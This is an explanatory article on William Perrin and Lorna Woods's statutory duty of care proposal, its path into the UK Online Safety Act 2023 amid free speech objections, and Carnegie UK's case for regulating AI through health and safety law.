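# William Perrin's statutory duty of care and the regulation of AI in the UK

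## William Perrin and the duty of care proposal, 2017 to 2019

William Perrin is a former British civil servant and a trustee of Carnegie UK, a charity that works on wellbeing. In 2018 and 2019 he and Lorna Woods, professor of internet law at the University of Essex, developed a proposal for regulating social media in the UK. An Act of Parliament would place the companies under a statutory duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, and a regulator would enforce it. The proposal shaped the Online Safety Act 2023, which puts safety duties on search engines, pornography sites and services where users encounter each other's content. Carnegie UK later argued for governing AI in the same way.

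Sources differ slightly on how much of the Act goes back to the proposal. *Tracking the work of Professor Lorna Woods OBE and colleagues*, published by Woods's employer, the University of Essex, credits the group's work with bringing the Act about. The International Institute of Communications' profile, *William Perrin*, states only that the model "seemed to form the basis" of the government's plans.

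Perrin worked on regulation for almost all of his 15 years or so in the civil service, with some of that work succeeding and some not, according to the same profile. He managed the Communications White Paper that led to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. From 2001 to 2004 he advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, on communications, gambling and the licensing of pubs and clubs. He then founded Talk About Local, a community journalism start-up, and ran it from 2009 to 2018, according to another profile, the RSA's *William Perrin*. The Queen made him an OBE in October 2020 for services to technology and internet safety policy, according to the official notice, The Gazette's *Order of the British Empire* (2020).

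Perrin described the origin of the proposal to Samarthya-Howard (2024), in *Technology companies can be regulated like every other thing on earth*, an interview for the Solutions Journalism Network. In 2017 he attended a meeting where children's charities described terrible things that had happened to children online. A young representative of Facebook answered, in Perrin's paraphrase, that technology brought joy to hundreds of millions of people, that these things just happen, and that neither the company nor the government could do much about them. Perrin, who had dealt with the oil, gas and gambling industries in government, was infuriated. He told Woods there had to be a way to regulate these companies, and by his account she found one within a week or two. He is emphatic that the legal idea was hers, and his own part was to take it to officials, charities and the companies.

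He was speaking seven years later, and documents from the time show a slower start. Woods and Perrin (2019) date their collaboration to 2016 in *Online harm reduction*, their consolidated report of April 2019. That year they helped the MP Anna Turley with a bill against malicious communications on social media. They approached Carnegie UK in January 2018. Their series of blog posts opened on 27 February with *Can Society Rein in Social Media?* (Perrin and Woods, 2018), which said only that a duty of care would "most likely" be at the heart of the model. A week may well have been enough for the core idea. The rest took more than a year, through seven posts by 10 May 2018, an update in January 2019 and the April report, and parts of it changed during that time.

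### Social media as a place

Much of the debate at the time was about whether a social media company is a publisher, responsible for what appears on its pages, or a neutral intermediary with legal immunity. In *Harm Reduction In Social Media*, the first outline of the scheme, Perrin and Woods (2018) wrote, "This debate goes nowhere". They instead compared a social network to a physical place such as an office, a bar or a theme park. A theme park's operator does not control what visitors say to each other, but does decide the park's layout and how many staff to employ. A social media company makes similar choices when it writes its terms of service, builds its software and decides how much to spend on enforcing its rules.

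*Internet Harm Reduction* (Woods and Perrin, 2019), the January 2019 update, supported the proposal with legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's 1999 argument that computer code is the architecture of cyberspace, permitting some behaviour and prohibiting other behaviour. Woods and Perrin added that code also nudges people. They concluded that companies that choose the architecture should answer for its reasonably foreseeable risks.

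This is mainly why they preferred systemic regulation, which covers how a company designs and runs a service rather than decisions on single posts. They also had practical reasons. Ofcom regulates broadcasters by judging individual programmes, and that method would not scale to social media. Parliament could not write a rule for every kind of activity on a large network, but a duty to achieve an outcome can stay the same while the software changes daily. In *Harm reduction in social media*, a post comparing regulatory models, Perrin and Woods (2018) also considered telecommunications law, the closest in subject matter. They thought it too "top-down" for a fast-moving sector and disliked Ofcom's power under it to stop a company from providing its service altogether.

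Woods and Perrin also had a legal reason to focus on how platforms worked. The EU's E-Commerce Directive, which still bound the UK, shielded companies from liability for material they hosted for others, as long as they acted quickly once they knew of a problem. Woods and Perrin read that immunity as covering the material but leaving room for rules about how the platform worked, such as how fast its removal system should operate.

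Finally, they argued that a systemic duty restricts free speech less, because it doesn't target any particular type of speech and a company can often meet it without deleting anything, for example by checking users' ages or improving its reporting tools.

That last argument is weaker than the others. The duty still needs a list of harms, and several of those harms are things people say to each other. The design offers a real protection by keeping the regulator out of decisions about particular posts, but it is not neutral about content, and free speech critics soon attacked the proposal on this ground.

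### The precedents in health and safety law

The main model was the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act lists a few measures, such as safe machinery and training, and otherwise leaves employers to assess their own risks and choose other measures. Detailed regulations and licences apply only to serious hazards, such as the storage of explosives. The Health and Safety Executive inspects workplaces, can order improvements or prohibit a dangerous activity, and prosecutes as a last resort. Section 3 adds a duty towards non-employees whom the work may affect.

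"Reasonably practicable" is a narrower standard than "possible". An employer may leave out a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. So an employer can comply with the duty even if someone is harmed.

The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957 is closer to the theme park comparison. It requires occupiers of land or buildings to take reasonable care that visitors will be reasonably safe for the purpose of their visit. But no regulator enforces it, so an injured visitor has to sue. Perrin and Woods (2018), in *Who should regulate to reduce harm in social media services?*, thought relying on lawsuits was tolerable between a homeowner and a builder but hopeless between one user and a multinational. They therefore took their scheme's enforcement model from the 1974 Act.

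Ordinary negligence law would not have worked either. A claimant in negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the damage, and that the damage was not too remote. Judges are reluctant to compensate mental injury short of a recognised psychiatric illness, and they rarely hold a defendant liable for what third parties did. A person driven to despair by strangers on a social network would face both obstacles. When a regulator enforces a statutory duty, nobody has to prove that a particular post injured a particular person. The regulator instead judges whether the company responded reasonably to the risk.

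The workplace comparison is imperfect because an employer directs its staff and a platform does not direct its users. Woods and Perrin pointed to waste law as an example of responsibility for other people's conduct, under which a householder can be prosecuted if a builder illegally dumps the household's rubbish.

### Who owes the duty, and for which harms

Under the draft duty in the April 2019 report, every "qualifying operator" would have to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that users of its service are "free from harm arising from its operation or use". The operator would also have to run its business so that people who do not use the service but may be affected by it are not "appreciably harmed", a lower level of protection that follows section 3 of the 1974 Act. An example in the report is a woman whose intimate images someone posts on a network she has never joined.

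The proposed duty of care would cover services that have a strong element of two-way or group communication and display users' content publicly or to a large audience. It would exclude the press and broadcasters because they already have their own detailed regimes. In *Which social media services should be regulated for harm reduction?*, Perrin and Woods (2018) proposed that the regulator keep the list of qualifying services, because they saw a danger to free speech in letting ministers decide who was on it.

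Parliament would name the main harms and leave the list open. The April report has six headings:

- threats, including harassment and hate crime
- economic harm, such as fraud and counterfeiting
- harm to national security
- emotional harm
- harm to young people
- harm to justice and democracy

Emotional harm is the hardest of these harms to define. Perrin and Woods wanted companies to act before distress reached the level of a psychiatric injury, for instance when many people abuse one person at once, but they admitted that the law would need wording to exclude the ordinary annoyances of life. They found a reassuring precedent in broadcasting, where Ofcom had applied a standard of "offensive and harmful material" since 2003. This shows that a regulator can define harm, but it is weaker evidence that the definition can be applied to millions of users, and they gave that difficulty as their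 reason for not copying broadcasting law.

The limit on all of this is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable". Some risks are obvious because the harm has happened before in similar circumstances. Others are less obvious, but a company that thought about its service would see them coming. If a foreseeable risk is material, the company must take reasonable steps against it. It would not breach the duty by failing to guard against an unknown danger, which is how judges already treat employers. (The regulator, in deciding which harms to add, would follow the precautionary principle and act on emerging evidence.)

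What counts as reasonable depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the company's resources and the people it serves. A general service open to children would need a very low tolerance for harmful behaviour, while a site for sports fans could allow rougher talk. Because the standard is flexible, the Act does not specify exactly what a company must do. Woods and Perrin expected codes of practice to fill that gap.

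### The harm reduction cycle

The scheme works through a loop, which Perrin and Woods (2018) first set out in full in *How would a social media harm regulator work?* on 10 May 2018. The loop appears in the April 2019 report with few changes.

1. The regulator drafts a template for measuring the scope, quantity and impact of harms, and consults the public and the companies on it.
2. Each company measures harm on its own service and publishes the results as a baseline.
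3. The company publishes an action plan. The plan states what it has already done, what it will do next, when it expects a measurable effect and how far it expects each harm to fall. Users, victims, charities and the regulator comment.
4. The company carries out the plan, allows time for it to work, and measures again.

If harm has risen or stayed level, the company must plan again, and the regulator may conclude that it is in breach. If harm has fallen, the next plan builds on whatever worked. The next round also covers new harms. A company does not have to accept every suggestion, but the regulator considers its responses when judging whether it took reasonable steps.

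The proposal compared this with pollution control, where a firm tests its emissions, invests to reduce them and tests again. Harm is harder to count than emissions, so companies would measure how often certain "artefacts" occur rather than the effect on each individual. Artefacts are types of content and system features, such as the behaviour of a recommendation algorithm, that a code treats as likely to cause harm. Companies would count them using sampling and complaints records, without constantly monitoring everyone.

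The count could fall because abuse had moved to another service, and the report gives the regulator the task of watching for that. Its evidence that online harm can be measured at all comes from a survey that Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, published in September 2018. In it, 13% of adults reported having experienced scams, fraud or identity theft. The survey shows that people can describe what has happened to them, but no one had yet tested whether a company could honestly measure harm on its own service and then reduce it.

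Woods and Perrin wanted Ofcom to run the scheme, mainly because using an existing regulator would be faster than creating one. Ofcom itself had taken three years to go from White Paper to opening and had cost £120 million in 2018 prices. The Health and Safety Executive had over 800 scientists and analysts but lacked deep expertise in online industries. Woods and Perrin estimated that regulation would cost in the low tens of millions of pounds a year and wanted the industry to pay, under the "polluter pays" principle that whoever creates a risk should meet its costs.

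They proposed fining companies that did not comply up to €20 million or 4% of annual global turnover, whichever was higher, a scale borrowed from EU data protection law. The regulator could also issue enforcement notices, or make a company display its offence on the screen its users see most. They were much warier of blocking a service or jailing its directors. Shutting down a whole network because of one bad part would silence everyone else on it.

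### What changed between 2018 and April 2019

The table compares the May 2018 posts with the April 2019 report.

| | May 2018 | April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of service | More than about 1,000,000 users | No threshold |
| Messaging | Mostly excluded | Included where groups are large or public |
| Search engines | Excluded | Left open |
| People protected | Users | Users and affected non-users |
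| Harms | Six headings | The same six, with more on fraud, disinformation and addictive design |
| Individual right to sue | Yes, for systemic failings | No; advocacy groups could complain to the regulator |
| Maximum company fine | €20 million or 4% of turnover | Unchanged |
| Directors | Prison raised as an open question | Personal fines suggested; strong caution about prison |

The authors dropped the size threshold because people they consulted, including children's advocates, told them that terrible harm could occur on small networks. They noted that even the smallest sandwich shop has to follow food hygiene rules. Industry representatives objected that regulation might burden small firms and new entrants most. The authors replied that regulation would be proportionate, so a start-up could concentrate on its obvious high risks and the regulator would expect more from a large company.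 That is sensible, though it leaves a small firm dependent on the regulator's good judgement.

Perrin and Woods also reversed their position on the right to sue. In May 2018, in *Reducing harm in social media through a duty of care*, Perrin and Woods (2018) told general readers that people would be able to sue a company for a systemic failing. By January 2019 they had dropped this right. They reasoned that, with little legal aid available, few people could afford to use it, and that lawsuits alongside a regulator would complicate the law for companies and courts. People could still bring existing claims such as defamation, but enforcing the new duty would fall almost entirely to the regulator. To guard against a "dilatory regulator", they proposed a "super-complaint", which would let a nominated group formally bring a systemic problem to the regulator.

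They thought personal fines on directors might work for charismatic founders who still help design their services. But they noted that insurance routinely covers many types of fine, and that a British penalty might not affect a director of a company based abroad.

### An election as a foreseeable risk

As an example of the method, Perrin told Samarthya-Howard that a social media company should treat an election as a "foreseeable risk event". The company knows that a campaign is coming and what happened in earlier ones. After the 2017 general election, the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards, found that a significant proportion of candidates had suffered harassment, abuse and intimidation. It named the widespread use of social media as the most significant factor. No company could plausibly claim that this danger was unknown. Intimidation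 of people in politics that goes beyond robust debate falls under the heading of harm to justice and democracy.

Perrin would have the company first interview candidates about what they had been through. The interviews would contribute to the cycle's baseline, perhaps along with the number of threats and the hours the company took to answer a report. The second limb of the duty would still cover candidates who had left the service because of the abuse. The company would then write a risk assessment and, "with a regulator looking over your shoulder", a plan to reduce the risks. Perrin suggests tools that let politicians turn off certain types of abuse, and a help line that responds promptly to those under heavy attack. Ofcom would comment on the plan but would not rule on whether a particular insult should stay up.

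After polling day, the company would go back to the candidates and measure again. If threats had barely fallen and calls to the help line had gone unanswered, the company would have to produce a better plan for the next election, and Ofcom could find that it had not taken reasonable steps. General elections can be five years apart, so this process would be slow unless it also covered local elections. Someone would also still have to decide what counted as robust debate.

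*Increased online safety for people involved in the democratic process* (Perrin and Woods, 2021) still presented measures of this kind as pragmatic and simple two years after the report. In the 2024 interview, Perrin called the protection of the political process "one absolutely vital thing we failed on" and said he was still campaigning for it.

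## Free speech objections and the making of the Online Safety Act, 2018 to 2023

Free speech critics attacked the duty of care within months of its publication. The most methodical case came from Graham Smith, a London solicitor who edits the textbook *Internet Law and Regulation* and writes the blog Cyberleagle. Woods answered many of the same points in late 2019, and the dispute continued until Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023.

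### What the owner of a place answers for

Smith (2018), in *Take care with that social media duty of care*, considered the comparison between a social network and a bar or theme park. He saw some truth in it, because users of a platform deal with each other directly, as visitors to a bar do. But occupiers of physical places must guard against physical injury and damage to property. The law only occasionally holds them liable for what one visitor does to another and, by Smith's account, does not hold them liable for what visitors say.

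He drew his examples from court cases. In one, a guest at a members' club stabbed two others. The Court of Appeal held that the club owed its guests a duty of care but had not breached it, since nothing had suggested that the man would turn violent. In another, Reading Football Club did breach its duty when visiting fans broke lumps of concrete off its dilapidated terraces and injured a policeman with them. Fans had done much the same at that ground less than four months earlier. Both cases involved physical injury, and alcohol at the club and loose concrete at the ground had added to the danger. A theme park, by contrast, has no duty to check what people say while walking around its grounds.

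This weakens the analogy more than the proposal. Parliament can create a duty that judges never have, and Woods and Perrin had themselves said that ordinary negligence law was inadequate for harm that is not physical. Smith replied that they were assuming their conclusion that a duty of care ought to cover such harm at all. He was right that the theme park comparison can't settle whether it should. Health and safety law shows that a regulator can enforce a general duty, but not that speech is a suitable subject for one.

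Smith also disputed the claim that online harm is an external cost of the company's product, like pollution. He thought this was like equating a locomotive's sparks with its passengers' conversations.

Woods replied in December 2019 in Carnegie UK's *The Carnegie Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*. She divided communication on a platform into four stages: people create content, the service spreads it, others engage with it, and the service sometimes deletes it. The company makes design choices at every stage. Like counts can encourage outrageous posts, autoplay determines which video comes next, and "streaks" put pressure on users to keep communicating. Changing these features seldom stops anyone from speaking. If a service removes its retweet button, a user can still copy and paste the text. She added that freedom of speech is not a right to maximum reach.

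So the company does create some of the risk itself, and Woods had the stronger argument about features like these. But her argument did not remove the need to judge speech, because the danger of a recommendation system depends on what it recommends.

### Harm without a common measure

Any doctor can see a stab wound, but Smith argued that harm from words depends on how a person evaluates and reacts to them, so a platform would have to predict the psychological effect of one stranger's words on another. Setting a threshold would not solve this, because the lower the threshold, the more legitimate speech the platform would suppress.

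He cited *Rhodes v OPO*. The Court of Appeal had stopped an author from publishing an uncut memoir of the abuse he had suffered, because reading it might cause his child psychiatric harm. The Supreme Court allowed publication. It held that the lower court had ignored the author's interest in telling his story and the public's interest in hearing it, and noted that no general law forbids publishing distressing facts.

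The digital rights charity Open Rights Group made a related point about evidence in *Perrin and Woods Duty of Care*. The paper credits the proposal with moving the debate away from whether platforms are publishers. It distinguishes crimes that nearly everyone wants to stop, such as fraud and child abuse images, from conduct such as racism or bullying, where people often dispute whether a particular post did harm. Platforms already have business reasons to act against the crimes. For the disputed conduct, the charity expected a regulator to fall back on what society finds offensive. A regulator that acted only on objectively established harm might look like a failure.

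Woods, Perrin and their Carnegie colleague Maeve Walsh had a chance to be more exact when they wrote Carnegie UK's *Draft Online Harm Reduction Bill*, also in December 2019. Its list of harms largely follows the April 2019 report, except that emotional harm no longer has its own heading. This looks like a small concession, since the list is expressly open and the general duty behind it is unchanged. Woods, Perrin and Walsh chose harms that seemed to fall within the grounds on which the European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict speech. This gives the list a legal basis, but a company still can't tell from it how much distress is too much, so Smith's objection stands on this point.

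### Who decides which lawful speech to discourage

Smith's most serious objection concerned the rule of law. People should be able to know in advance what the law requires, and courts distrust vague laws because such laws leave policy to whoever enforces them. In *A Ten Point Rule of Law Test for a Social Media Duty of Care*, Smith (2019) listed ten matters that any law imposing such a duty should make clear. They include which effects on a reader count as harmful, how much risk triggers the duty, what a platform must do about that risk, and whether likely damage to lawful speech would cancel the duty.

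He anticipated the reply that a regulator would fill in the details. "The regulator is not an alchemist", he wrote, and could not make a vague rule certain. If vagueness is bad because it invites arbitrary decisions, Parliament does no better by handing those decisions to an agency than to a police officer.

Woods and her colleagues relied on human rights law to protect free speech. The Human Rights Act 1998 makes it unlawful for a public authority such as Ofcom to breach Convention rights. Any interference with speech must pursue a legitimate aim, have a basis in law and be necessary in a democratic society. The draft Bill would also have barred Ofcom from requiring companies to monitor all content, and made Ofcom report to Parliament every year on how it had balanced competing rights.

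These limits on Ofcom partly answer the fear of arbitrary censorship, but they do less to protect a user whose post is removed. Convention rights bind states, not companies, and Woods conceded that it was unclear whether a platform's decision would count as the state's when the law left the platform free to choose its methods. That freedom makes the duty less intrusive on companies, but it also makes it harder for users to challenge removals. Human rights law also doesn't supply the certainty Smith wanted. It requires any interference with a right to have a reasonably clear basis in law, which gives critics a ground for challenging an unclear law in court.

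Smith was also unpersuaded by the precedent of broadcasting, where Ofcom has long decided what is "harmful", because broadcasters are a few licensed companies and the speakers online would be millions of individuals.

The danger remained that companies would delete too much. Smith thought that the precautionary principle suited pollution, but that applying it to speech meant suppressing material before anyone had judged it. An appeal process helps the person who posted, but not the readers who never see the post. Woods agreed that blocking uploads with filters is more severe than removing posts later. She treated takedown as a last resort and acknowledged that free speech concerns "take centre stage" when it is used.

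The draft Bill, however, did not write that order of preference into the duty. It would have required companies to take "appropriate" measures against risk, but left the choice of measures to them. A company that feared a large fine could have chosen deletion over redesign if it thought deletion was cheaper.

### The White Paper of April 2019

The proposal had meanwhile gained powerful supporters. Perrin told Samarthya-Howard that he wrote about it for *The Observer* in spring 2018 and that *The Daily Telegraph* rang a couple of days later, wanting to build a campaign on it. Right-wing newspapers then demanded protection for children on their front pages, while their columnists called the idea an attack on free speech. Perrin says the companies' executives also helped the proposal by treating parliamentary committees with such contempt that they lost a chance to escape regulation altogether.

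By April 2019 two parliamentary committees, the UK's Chief Medical Officers, the children's charity NSPCC and the Labour Party had all recommended some form of duty of care, according to Carnegie UK's *Trust Welcomes Online Harms White Paper* (2019). The government adopted the idea on 8 April in its *Online Harms White Paper*, which promised an independent regulator and the first attempt anywhere to deal with a "comprehensive spectrum of online harms" in a single framework.

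Smith concluded of the White Paper, in a post excerpted by WILMap (2019), that if good intentions paved the road to hell, "this was a motorway". In *The Rule of Law and the Online Harms White Paper*, Smith (2019) then applied his ten tests to it and found that it failed eight. It passed on clarity about who was owed the duty, because it was clear that nobody was. Users would be unable to sue, so he saw the scheme as a grant of discretion to a regulator rather than a duty of care. The same could be said of the Woods and Perrin version, which had dropped the right to sue three months earlier. The White Paper also passed on clarity about what speech might count as harmful, but only because the range had no limit. Its harms extended to "undermining our respect and tolerance for each other".

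Smith also saw a change of principle. Governments had long held that whatever is illegal offline should be illegal online. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, Smith traced how ministers had replaced "illegal" with "unacceptable", which allowed stricter law for the internet than for anywhere else. The academic critics Leiser and Harbinja accepted that duties of care work well in some settings but expected this one to lead platforms to block legal content.

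Woods, Perrin and Walsh, who had proposed the duty of care, also asked the government to define it better and objected that the government's plans favoured reacting to harm over safe design, according to the University of Essex's *Social Media Duty of Care team reply to government White Paper* (2019). In *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, Woods (2019) wrote that the plans put too much emphasis on removing content, with a separate code for each type.

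Some of the critics wanted something close to this. Open Rights Group's *Response to Consultation on the Online Harms White Paper* (2020) calls the government's model "a censorship regime", yet it also asks for regulation to start from what companies do around content. Both sides disliked a law built on lists of bad posts, but they disagreed about whether a general duty to prevent harm could avoid becoming such a law.

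### The draft Bill and the foundation duty

The December 2019 draft Bill was written partly to show that the law could be short. It had 20 sections, because it added the new duty to Ofcom's existing powers under the Communications Act 2003. The government's draft Online Safety Bill of 12 May 2021 was 145 pages long, as Carnegie UK (2021) pointed out the same day.

The government had replaced the single duty with separate duties for illegal content and for content harmful to children, and the largest services would have another for content harmful to adults. Critics were still dissatisfied. Index on Censorship's *The Problems With The Duty of Care* (2021) described the duty as "a flawed concept" and the Bill as the biggest change in the state's role over free speech since 1695, when press licensing lapsed in England.

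In *The Online Safety Bill* (November 2021), Woods, Perrin and Walsh proposed rebuilding the Bill around one "foundation duty". Each service would have to assess the risks its systems created and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The duties on illegal content and on children would build on this duty. The separate duty for adults would be removed, since the foundation duty would already protect them. Instead of using categories based on size, Ofcom would apply stricter rules to services with riskier profiles.

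They made some changes that met Smith's criticisms. Parliament would list the priority harms in a schedule to the Act, and each service would have to assess the risks to free expression and privacy. But they also widened the definition of harm beyond individuals to include harm to democracy and to groups with protected characteristics, although Smith had called harm to society a "hopelessly vague" idea.

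The parliamentary committee examining the draft Bill moved some way towards Carnegie UK's position. Carnegie UK was pleased that the committee's report returned the focus to companies' systems and that much of the detail matched the foundation duty. The government kept its own structure, and when the full Bill appeared in March 2022, Carnegie UK found it still too complex, with the safety objectives buried in a schedule near the back.

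Perrin and Woods gave evidence to the MPs examining the Bill on 26 May 2022. According to Hansard, Perrin objected that ministers had not said which "priority harms" to adults the Bill would cover and planned to name them later in secondary legislation. He said this left companies and victims uncertain and made the Bill "rather hard to scrutinise". He suggested new schedules listing the harms to adults and to children. Smith had been asking Parliament to specify the harms since 2019, though he would probably have chosen different ones.

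Woods told the MPs that the separate risk assessments were circular, because a company had to know what type of content it had before it could assess the risk. She wanted one overarching assessment of what the system was doing. Another witness, William Moy, warned that anything done at the scale of the internet has to be simple enough for "dumb robots". His warning supports precise definitions, and it also helps explain why Woods preferred to change a service's design before harmful material spread.

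### The end of "legal but harmful" for adults

In late 2022 the government removed the duties on content that was legal but harmful to adults. These would have required the largest services to assess the risk from types of content that ministers named, state in their terms of service how they would treat each type, and apply those terms consistently. A service could have chosen to leave the material up, but critics expected an official list of harmful lawful speech to push companies towards removing it.

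The government called its replacement for the adult duty the "triple shield". Services must remove illegal content, and the largest must also enforce their own rules and give adults tools to filter out certain material, such as posts promoting self-harm or racist abuse. Carnegie UK's *Online harms resource page* shows that the charity defended the old adult duty in November 2022 and was proposing amendments to strengthen the triple shield by April 2023.

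Ministers would no longer name the lawful speech that large services had to address in their terms, which was a substantial win for Smith's side. But companies still set the rules for lawful speech between adults. Open Rights Group's *ORG Regulation Report II* (2020) had already objected to corporate policing replacing public justice, and the triple shield did little to address that objection.

### The Act compared with the proposal

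The Online Safety Act became law on 26 October 2023. The table compares it with the two Carnegie drafts.

| | Carnegie drafts, 2019 and 2021 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Duties | One general duty; in 2021, a foundation with two specific duties on top | Many separate duties, with no general one beneath them |
| Harms | An open list in 2019, including fraud and threats to democracy; a broad definition with listed priorities in 2021 | Illegal content and content harmful to children; fraudulent advertising on the largest services |
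| Small, high-risk services | Covered like any other, with rules that follow risk | Covered for illegal content and children; most extra duties fall on designated services |
| Ministers' powers | Consulted on codes in 2019, with no power to write them; powers cut back in 2021 | Can direct Ofcom to change a draft code for exceptional reasons, such as national security |
| Adults | Protected by the general duty | Protected from illegal content; otherwise by companies' own rules and filtering tools |

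The first row matters most, because a general duty would also cover harms that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed the law. The Act mostly sets out specific duties instead. Open Rights Group's *Free expression online* lists six sets of duties for every user-to-user service, including record-keeping and risk assessments for illegal content, and more for services that children are likely to use. The duty of care remains in the risk assessments and in the regulator's role of checking them, but each assessment concerns a type of content that Parliament has defined.

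That structure gives more certainty than the White Paper did. Parliament also strengthened the protections for speech and privacy as the Bill went through, according to *The Online Safety Act's approach to protecting freedom of expression*, a guide by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The difficulty now lies in deciding whether a post is illegal, which a service must usually do without a court and often without knowing what the speaker intended. The test under the Act is whether there are reasonable grounds to infer that someone has committed an offence and has no defence. Judging illegality was one of the main subjects of Smith's 2022 submission on the *Online Safety Bill* to the same committee of MPs.

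Defenders of the Act, such as a campaigner in PoliticsHome's *Claims Online Safety Act curbs free speech ring hollow*, reply that nothing in it requires the removal of lawful speech. That is correct about the text as it applies to adults, but it does not address incentives. In an analysis published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2025), a supporter of the law says it gives platforms strong economic reasons to err on the side of caution. That supporter and the late computer scientist Ross Anderson had predicted this in 2023 and considered it an acceptable drawback. Smith had predicted it in 2018 and considered it unacceptable.

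### What Perrin counts as won and lost

In 2024, Perrin told Samarthya-Howard that he had been surprised both by what the Act included and by what it left out. The government accepted a measure against online cruelty to animals that hardly anyone had campaigned for. The campaign lost most of the protection for adults against racial and religious abuse, and won less than it wanted for women. Perrin called the outcome on suicide "perverse", because broadcasters have to treat the subject with great care while social media companies got no comparable rule protecting adults. He blames libertarians inside the governing party.

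Perrin dismisses the free speech objection as a failure to balance rights, arguing that in most legal systems the right to life outweighs the right to speak. This argument is strong when applied to a forum that encourages suicide, but much weaker against Smith, who was mostly concerned with speech that offends or upsets people without endangering lives.

Perrin's example of a small, dangerous service is a suicide site based in Texas. In 2023 the campaigners worked with a Conservative legislator to defeat the government in a vote, so that a service of any size could be placed in the category with the most duties because of its features alone. Perrin says that Ofcom was not keen to use the change and that small platforms "appear to have been left off". This overstates the gap, because the duties on illegal content apply to services of every size and encouraging suicide is a crime in the UK.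 The campaigners had hoped to extend the category's additional duties to small, dangerous services too.

He is also disappointed by the treatment of safety by design, which Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, had championed independently of Woods. He gives Lego's online platform as an example of the approach, since it moderates everything and omits some features that other services offer. The Act mentions safety by design but gives it weak emphasis, and Perrin says Ofcom therefore felt less need to focus on it. He considers design "the most powerful weapon" because one small change affects every child who uses the service.

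## Carnegie UK's case for regulating AI the same way, 2018 to 2023

Carnegie UK took an interest in AI almost as early as in social media. On 23 May 2018, thirteen days after Perrin and Woods finished their first series of blog posts, the Labour peer Lord Stevenson of Balmacara tabled a written question that he had worked on with the charity. According to the parliamentary records site Parallel Parliament, he asked how far section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act applied to AI and machine learning software in the workplace. He named three uses: controlling physical things, designing articles for the workplace, and supporting human decisions that affect people's health and safety. He also asked whether testing regimes existed for each use.

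Baroness Buscombe replied for the government on 5 June that section 6 applies to such software. She said it requires whatever testing is necessary to make a product safe but doesn't specify the tests, so designers, manufacturers, importers and suppliers have to develop their own.

Carnegie UK cited this answer in each of its later submissions on AI. In evidence to MPs on the labour market, it called the government's position "exceptionally clear and comprehensive". The answer was clear but not comprehensive, because Buscombe did not address the three uses separately, and it is doubtful that section 6 covers the third. A minister's answer also does not bind a court. According to a guide by the law firm Pinsent Masons, section 6 covers "plant" (any machinery, equipment or appliance) for use by people at work, and components of plant. Software inside a robot easily fits this definition, but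 a program that advises a manager on shift lengths fits less well.

When later asked what section 6 testing its own AI software had gone through, the Department for Work and Pensions, Buscombe's old department, did not name any. Its reply is also on Parallel Parliament.

### What section 6 requires

Sections 2 and 3 of the Act concern employers. Section 6 of the Health and Safety at Work Act reaches further up the supply chain, to anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an article for use at work. They must:

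- ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that the article is safe when a person at work sets, uses, cleans or maintains it
- carry out the necessary testing or arrange for someone else to do it
- give customers adequate information about the use they designed or tested the article for, and about the conditions for using it safely
- send customers revised information if a serious risk comes to light later

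Designers and manufacturers must also carry out any research they need to discover risks and reduce them.

The section has limits that matter for AI. A firm need not repeat someone else's tests if it can reasonably rely on the results. It is responsible only for matters within its control, and not for dangers nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A supplier can also be relieved of part of the duty if the customer promises in writing to take specified safety steps. An importer, however, is also responsible for what a foreign designer did. That could matter a great deal because so many leading models are American, although it is unclear whether a British firm that uses a model on an American server counts as importing it.

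### Returning the cost to the producer

Carnegie UK turned this point about workplace law into a general argument in three submissions. It sent the first to the Commons Science and Technology Committee in December 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carnegie UK (2022) began with the economic argument that a company using AI will tend to take more risk if workers, customers or third parties bear some of the costs. A duty of care makes the company spend money on testing and precautions, so it has to take those costs into account when deciding what to produce and how.

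This is the "polluter pays" principle again, and it suits AI better than it suited social media. An AI model's output is much more like the sparks from Smith's locomotive than the passengers' conversations, because the company's own product generates it, even if a user's request helps to shape it.

Carnegie UK wanted a general duty as a baseline for all uses of AI, with extra rules for particular sectors. The Online Safety Bill, which dealt with recommendation algorithms and automated moderation, could count as one such set of rules. Existing regulators would continue to lead regulation in their own industries and check how companies assessed the risks of their AI systems. If regulators needed more staff or skills, the companies they regulated should pay, or the government should if it funded the regulator directly. Carnegie UK also saw a tactical benefit in a baseline that applied to every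 technology, because it would stop companies from escaping scrutiny by claiming that AI was special.

In December 2022 Carnegie UK argued that existing frameworks were sufficient for governing AI. By June 2023 it was urging ministers to map the gaps in them, and in September it asked for new statutory powers for regulators.

The September submission went to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In it, Carnegie UK (2023) argued that both the developers of a model and the organisations that deploy it should be accountable for their choices. It gave the example of the 2020 *Bridges* case, about South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. The court held that the police should have checked whether the software was biased, so a deployer could not rely on a tool without checking it.

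*Bridges* supports only half of the argument. It concerned a public body with special duties under equality law, and it did not make the developer liable. A deployer can also check a product only as far as its access and expertise allow. Section 6 is more helpful because it requires the supplier to test the product and tell the customer what they need to know.

### The criticism of the AI White Paper

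The government's AI White Paper, published in March 2023, set out five broad principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply without new legislation. In its June response, Carnegie UK (2023) called this "wait and see" approach "fundamentally flawed". Under it, each regulator would notice problems in its own sector, gather evidence and then coordinate with the others. The charity argued that AI was spreading too fast for this, and that harmful features would be entrenched before the regulators had finished.

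Carnegie UK also found that the White Paper did not mention the protections that health and safety law already gave workers. It thought this omission encouraged the idea that AI was "some kind of shiny and new technology", separate from products that the law already regulated heavily. The government could easily have reminded companies that they still had to comply with existing law. This is one of the charity's best points, because it holds even if ministers were right to delay new legislation.

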